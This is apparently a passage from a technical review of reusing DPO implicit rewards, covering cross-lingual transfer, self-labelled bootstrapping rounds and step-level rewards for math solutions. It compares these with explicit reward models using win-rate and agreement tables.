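Preference data are scarce in most languages, so developers would like to reuse a reward learned in English. *Reuse Your Rewards* (2024) tested this with explicit reward models on summarization and open-ended dialogue, using reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. A reward model trained in one language consistently improved models that wrote in another. Human and language-model evaluators sometimes preferred the results to those from a reward model trained in the target language.

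Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, did something similar with an implicit reward. They started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained with DPO on English data. They translated 3,000 prompts into Spanish, Russian, German and French, and the model wrote ten responses to each prompt in each language. To score a French response, for example, they paired it with the English prompt and an instruction to answer in French, computed the implicit reward, and subtracted a penalty for length. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses became a new pair for DPO.

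The table shows how often the model beat GPT-4 Turbo in each language, in percent and corrected for length.

| | English | Spanish | Russian | German | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After English DPO | 17.2 | 11.3 | 11.1 | 10.2 | 11.6 |
| After round 1 | 20.5 | 14.5 | 16.0 | 14.5 | 17.1 |
| After round 2 | 21.2 | 16.9 | 18.1 | 17.9 | 17.1 |

The method also helped in three languages with less available text. In a separate run, the uncorrected win rate rose from 4.4 to 14.1 percent in Bengali, from 3.4 to 6.3 percent in Swahili, and from 14.2 to 29.6 percent in Thai, close to the 32.1 percent in English.

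One study compared several ways of computing the reward, including an explicit reward model with 13 billion parameters, and checked 100 pairs per language against GPT-4o's judgments. Small changes in how the reward was computed made a large difference.

| Reward | Agreement with GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| Implicit, English prompt and original response | 66% |
| Implicit, prompt in the response's language | 59% |
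| Implicit, response translated into English | 52% |
| Explicit | 63% |

The implicit reward's 3-point lead over the explicit reward is weak evidence. The explicit model had a different base model and was trained on different data. Yang and colleagues also took the pairs from the top and bottom of the implicit reward's own ranking, where it is most likely to be right, and they didn't train a policy with the explicit reward. Razin and colleagues' comparison is fairer because both kinds of reward had the same base models and data. In that comparison, the explicit rewards were more accurate on responses translated into French and Spanish.

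### A policy that labels its own responses

A developer can also use a DPO policy's implicit reward to continue training that policy in the same language. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) started from two published DPO models, a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. In each round, the policy generated 16 responses to each prompt, and the responses with the highest and lowest implicit reward formed a training pair for another run of DPO. In the main Zephyr experiment, half of the training pairs came from the original preference data, to keep the policy from forgetting what it had learned.

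They compared this with two alternatives that also need no new preference data. One had the policy grade its own responses from 0 to 5, and the other continued DPO on the original pairs. The table gives length-corrected win rates against GPT-4 Turbo.

| Source of the pairs | Zephyr, round 1 | Zephyr, round 2 | Llama 3, round 1 | Llama 3, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit reward | 19.0% | 20.7% | 25.1% | 27.6% |
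| Grades from the policy | 15.4% | 14.1% | 20.3% | 21.8% |
| Original pairs | 13.4% | 5.0% | 20.2% | 21.0% |

Over two rounds, the implicit reward added 8 to 9 points for both Zephyr, which started at 12.7 percent, and Llama 3, which started at 18.2 percent. Chen and colleagues saw no further improvement after three rounds.

Much of the gain depended on correcting the reward for length. Without a correction, the responses with the highest implicit reward were on average 1,031 characters longer than those with the lowest. Chen and colleagues subtracted a penalty for each character and set its size so that the two groups were about equally long. When Zephyr trained only on its own responses, one round raised its win rate to 18.9 percent with the penalty and to 13.3 percent without it. An overseer should therefore check an implicit reward for length bias before reusing it, as they should with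 an explicit one.

The choice of reference model matters too. Chen and colleagues computed each round's reward by comparing the latest policy with the one before it. In their second round, Yang and colleagues tried both the previous policy and the original fine-tuned model as the reference. The corrected win rate, averaged over the five languages, was 18.2 percent with the original model and 16.7 percent with the previous policy. Yang and colleagues suggest that biases such as length build up more easily when the reference model changes with the policy. If so, a developer who plans several rounds should keep the original reference model.

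Chen and colleagues also trained an explicit reward model from the same base on the same 60,000 pairs. On 500 pairs of Zephyr's responses, it agreed with GPT-4o 62 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for the implicit reward. An outside explicit model trained on 555,000 pairs agreed 66 percent of the time. An implicit reward may have an advantage on text that its own policy wrote. These pairs, too, were ones that the implicit reward had picked as best and worst, which favors it in this comparison. In Lin and colleagues' iterative test, each reward picked its own pairs, and the explicit reward produced the better policy.

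### Scoring a solution step by step

A policy's probability for a response is the product of its probabilities for the parts, so the implicit reward splits into a sum. Each step of a solution gets a reward of

β · log[π(step | prompt and earlier steps) / π₀(step | prompt and earlier steps)]

and these rewards add up to the implicit reward for the whole response. In the invented example below, beta is 0.5 and the third step contains an error.

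| Step | Policy ÷ reference | Reward for the step | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.4 | −0.46 | −0.16 |

Yuan and colleagues prove that the total so far also says something about how the solution may end. If r(x, y) is the implicit reward of a finished solution, then

total so far = β · log( average of exp(r(x, y)/β) )

where the average is over the ways in which the reference model might complete the solution. The reason is that exp(r(x, y)/β) is the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. Averaging this ratio over the reference model's completions removes the part that depends on the completion and leaves the ratio for the steps already written. Suppose two endings are equally likely and have rewards of 1 and −1. With a beta of 0.5, the total is 0.66, which lies between the average ending and the best one.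 A smaller beta moves it closer to the best.

This holds for any two language models, so it doesn't guarantee that the rewards are accurate. To test their accuracy, Yuan and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter models on 33,000 math problems with eight solutions each, labeled only by whether the final answer was correct. They then used each model to choose among 4, 16 or 64 solutions by three other models, judging every solution by its worst step. For comparison, they trained explicit reward models on the same solutions, using two methods to label each step. One of them, Math-Shepherd, estimates a step's label by completing the solution several times from that step and checking how often the answer is right.

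| Scoring model | Labels | Average accuracy of the chosen solutions |
|---|---|---|
| None (one solution) | None | 39.1% |
| Implicit, DPO | Final answers | 50.4% |
| Implicit, cross-entropy loss | Final answers | 48.4% |
| Implicit, KTO | Final answers | 45.7% |
| Explicit, Math-Shepherd | Each step | 47.8% |
| Explicit, AutoPSV | Each step | 45.7% |

Math-Shepherd required about 39 times as much computation for data and training as the implicit reward with the cross-entropy loss, which learns from individual solutions instead of pairs. This is the strongest evidence for an implicit reward in this section, because it needed less computation and, with DPO, was more accurate. But the explicit models learned from noisy, estimated step labels. AutoPSV first trains a model on the final answers alone, but only to estimate the step labels. Yuan and colleagues don't report how well that model chooses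 solutions, so their results don't isolate the effect of the reward's form.

The DPO model that was best at choosing solutions was poor at writing them. Its accuracy on math problems fell from 45.2 percent before training to 25.8 percent after. A developer couldn't deploy this model as a policy and would have to keep it only for scoring, which in practice makes it a separate reward model that computes its score from probabilities.

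Yuan and colleagues also found that they could score solutions without the reference model, which halves the computation. With 64 solutions to choose from, accuracy changed by no more than a point. They expect this to work when the starting model has already gone through preference training, as theirs had. But the implicit rewards in RM-Bench became much less accurate without the reference model, so leaving it out isn't safe as a general rule.

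Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, object that training on the sum of the step rewards gives every step equal credit for the result, so the rewards may not locate the error. They train an explicit classifier on final answers, with a loss that gives more weight to the steps that look most likely to be wrong. They report that it finds errors and chooses solutions better than earlier methods that learn from final answers. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) also gets step rewards from an explicit reward model, by subtracting its score at the end of one step from its score at the end of the next. A developer can therefore get feedback on each step without using step labels or an implicit reward.

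Implicit step rewards can also guide reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes PRIME, which combines them with a check of the final answer and keeps updating the scoring model on the policy's latest solutions. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) describes a method that learns step rewards for agents with a loss like DPO's, using the previous policy as the reference model. Both methods adjust the reward as the policy changes, so their success wouldn't show that a reward can be reused with a new policy without further training.

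### Possible reuse and equally good reuse

These experiments show that developers can reuse an implicit reward to choose responses, label new ones and transfer preferences to other languages. Showing that it works as well as an explicit reward requires a stricter test, in which researchers start both rewards from the same model and data, use each to select training pairs, and compare the resulting policies. Lin and colleagues' experiment met these conditions, and the explicit reward performed better, but they tested only one small model.

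None of these experiments reuses both kinds of reward with a later, stronger model, which is the reuse that matters most to the case for a separate reward model. In the worked example with a new reference model, the two rewards led to the same policy, but the example assumed that both were accurate for every response. Malik and colleagues' results suggest that even an explicit reward model may need refitting when the policy comes from a different line of training. In that case, the developer reuses the preference data and the training recipe rather than the reward model itself, and a developer who uses DPO can do the same.
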